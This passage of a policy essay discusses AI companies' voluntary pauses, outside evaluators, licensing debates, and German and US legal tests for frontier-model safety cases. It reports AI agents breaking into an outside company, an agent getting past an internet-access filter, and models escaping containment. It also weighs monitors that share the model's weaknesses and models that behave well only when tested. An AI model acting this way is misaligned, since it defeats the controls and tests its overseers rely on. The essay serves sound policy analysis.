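After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could no longer make the simplest safety argument about hacking, which is that its best models were unable to attack an outside company. Any safety case for their successors would therefore have to rely on controls or the models' good behavior.

### What the companies stopped on their own

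Developers halted some work in 2026 without a law requiring it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI then stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned such run remained on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra.

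On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported that by 25 September the company had also said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits during tests.

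Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that under the new version the company would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It still suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after break-ins by its own models that summer.

In November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend). It was moving more than 100 additional technical employees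 to safety work, and small-scale research continued.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next generation, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. He describes both measures as experiments, so the company can drop them at any time.

These pauses show that a large developer can stop a training run quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that companies would stop in time to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents, and each company decided what to stop and when conditions were good enough to resume. Both companies kept releasing frontier models, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, and Anthropic released two in the month it announced its delay.

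Competition explains much of this. A six-week delay uses up roughly a fifth of the average American lead over China. Anthropic's American competitors are much closer and could overtake it in six weeks. A rule that bound all of them would remove that danger, so a company that sincerely wants to slow down has a good reason to support legislation.

### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can judge a company's voluntary pause only if they can see what the company is doing. In October Anthropic began giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, employee-like access to its systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

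CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space at Anthropic but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

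Outside evaluation is better than a company report that outsiders cannot check, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have some reason to be lenient. Evaluators would not depend on the company's goodwill if a regulator chose them, as banking supervisors choose who inspects a bank.

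These proposals would depend on the regulator's independence. The most likely agency is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Amodei suggests that CAISSI could set capability thresholds. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have recently been reporting informally to a White House office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to consult a specialist official before stopping a model but could ignore the advice. Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima is a warning against arrangements like these.

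### Braking near the edge

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has published the sharpest criticism of safety cases. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026), written with Nathan Sheffield, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pressed them to approve the next model, so dangerous development might continue "with a stamp of approval."

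Westover also thinks that even perfect safety assessments would not be enough. Suppose a company had a machine that identified exactly which models would cause harm if deployed. The company could follow its assessments and still let thieves steal the research needed to build a dangerous model, because the machine would assess only deployment. The company might also stop too late. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. Waiting would also leave governments little time to negotiate a joint halt, and a promise to stop later would do less to convince China than slowing down now.

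Amodei's plan meets some of these objections. It covers training, internal use and security, and would slow the use of new models even if no one has found them dangerous. OpenAI calls for safety cases during training, which would also allow a halt before deployment. But neither proposal supplies the missing science, and a company that fails an assessment will have strong reasons to dispute it.

As a stopgap, Westover would bar developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for it. A fixed delay has the advantage that nobody needs to judge whether a model is safe. It is the same kind of rule as Amodei's wait, but two to three times as long. Westover would then seek an international ban until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely, whereas Amodei would keep building it under supervision.

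Westover concedes that safety cases could also stop development for too long, letting an adversary get ahead or delaying AI's benefits. If nobody knows how to make a sound case, strict auditors would reject every one, and the policy would become an unintended moratorium.

### Doubts about Anthropic's sincerity

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, agrees with much of Amodei's plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. In October he called the company's draft bill "pretty reasonable," though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he had pointed out that the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and that it did not do what Amodei's essay recommended. He predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong legislation.

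The October draft gives him good reason to be suspicious. It would have overridden some state laws, while Amodei argues in his essay that states should mostly be free to go further than Congress. It would also have required a judge's approval before officials could stop a model, and getting that approval might take too long in an emergency. Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put the company on the defensive, so the November essay may partly be a response to the criticism.

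Amodei says he will make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed a fair test of this, writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Legislators can judge the proposals without trusting Amodei, whatever Anthropic answers.

Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Without published conditions, nobody outside the company could tell when the promise required it to stop.

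### The White House's case against licensing

The Trump administration prefers what the president calls "tremendous self-policing" to sweeping legislation. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warns that large companies may use safety fears to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competitors. He and Trump also say officials will strictly enforce existing laws against companies that behave badly, and the FTC has opened an investigation of several AI developers.

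The worry that supervision would reduce competition is reasonable, since a trillion-dollar company can afford auditors and lawyers that a new one cannot. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this worry by putting the heaviest duties only on developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Requiring approval for every model would be more likely to protect the leading companies.

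The argument for relying on existing law is weaker. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that there is still no comprehensive federal AI law. The FTC's investigation concerns deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and existing laws mostly punish harm after it happens. The administration's conduct also counts against relying on them, because it stopped Anthropic's models in June and then designed a review system in private. If officials are going to hold back models anyway, a published standard and a right to a hearing would be fairer to developers and more useful to the public.

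### Two legal tests for a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that can already break into computers. The developer argues in its safety case that the model runs in a sealed environment and that a second AI system monitors it for escape attempts. In tests, each safeguard failed in one attempt out of 100, so the developer concludes that only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed.

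Germany's Kalkar ruling would require the developer to show that, according to the latest science, a catastrophe was practically excluded. The one-in-10,000 figure would not be enough, because the model could make thousands of attempts. The two safeguards might also share a weakness, for instance if the monitor were a copy of the model it monitored. The tests would reveal little about a model that behaved well only when it detected that it was being tested.

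The developer could reply that a successful escape is not a catastrophe, and that the steps from one to the other are as speculative as the fear that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. This is partly true, but nobody had seen the collider make a black hole, whereas several AI models have escaped. Many experts also seriously discuss how a more capable model might do lasting damage. The warning would probably be coherent enough to require precautions.

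An official who applied the nuclear standard strictly would therefore have to refuse permission until someone invented better safeguards. A much weaker model could pass, because its developer could show that it lacked the necessary capabilities. The German judges also largely left it to the government to weigh the scientific evidence, so a government determined to continue might accept the developer's case and win in court.

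The benzene ruling would require the regulator to show that the model posed a significant risk. This would be easy for ordinary hacking, because models have already broken into real companies. The regulator could probably justify strict rules on containment and security.

A halt for fear of a catastrophe would be much harder to justify. Suppose AI models had escaped 20 times without serious harm. The chance of catastrophe per escape could still be anywhere from zero to about 14%, with 95% confidence. Officials would need about 3,000 harmless escapes to rule out a chance of one in 1,000, the level Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant. Even that calculation assumes that every escape is equally dangerous, but each new model may be more capable than the last.

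The regulator could cite surveys in which AI experts estimate the chance of extinction from AI, since Stevens allowed cautious assumptions backed by reputable evidence. But a developer would answer that these figures are opinions, and could cite critics such as the *Breakthrough Journal*, a California think tank's magazine, which has questioned such estimates. Judges who wanted an estimate based on evidence of actual harm would probably side with the developer.

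The same safety case could therefore lead to a halt under the Kalkar standard and to continued training under the benzene standard. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the benzene ruling in requiring the government to justify an emergency order. Amodei's principle of blocking models whose safety lags behind their capabilities is closer to Kalkar if the developer must prove that safety has kept up. His essay leaves the required level of proof to future legislation.
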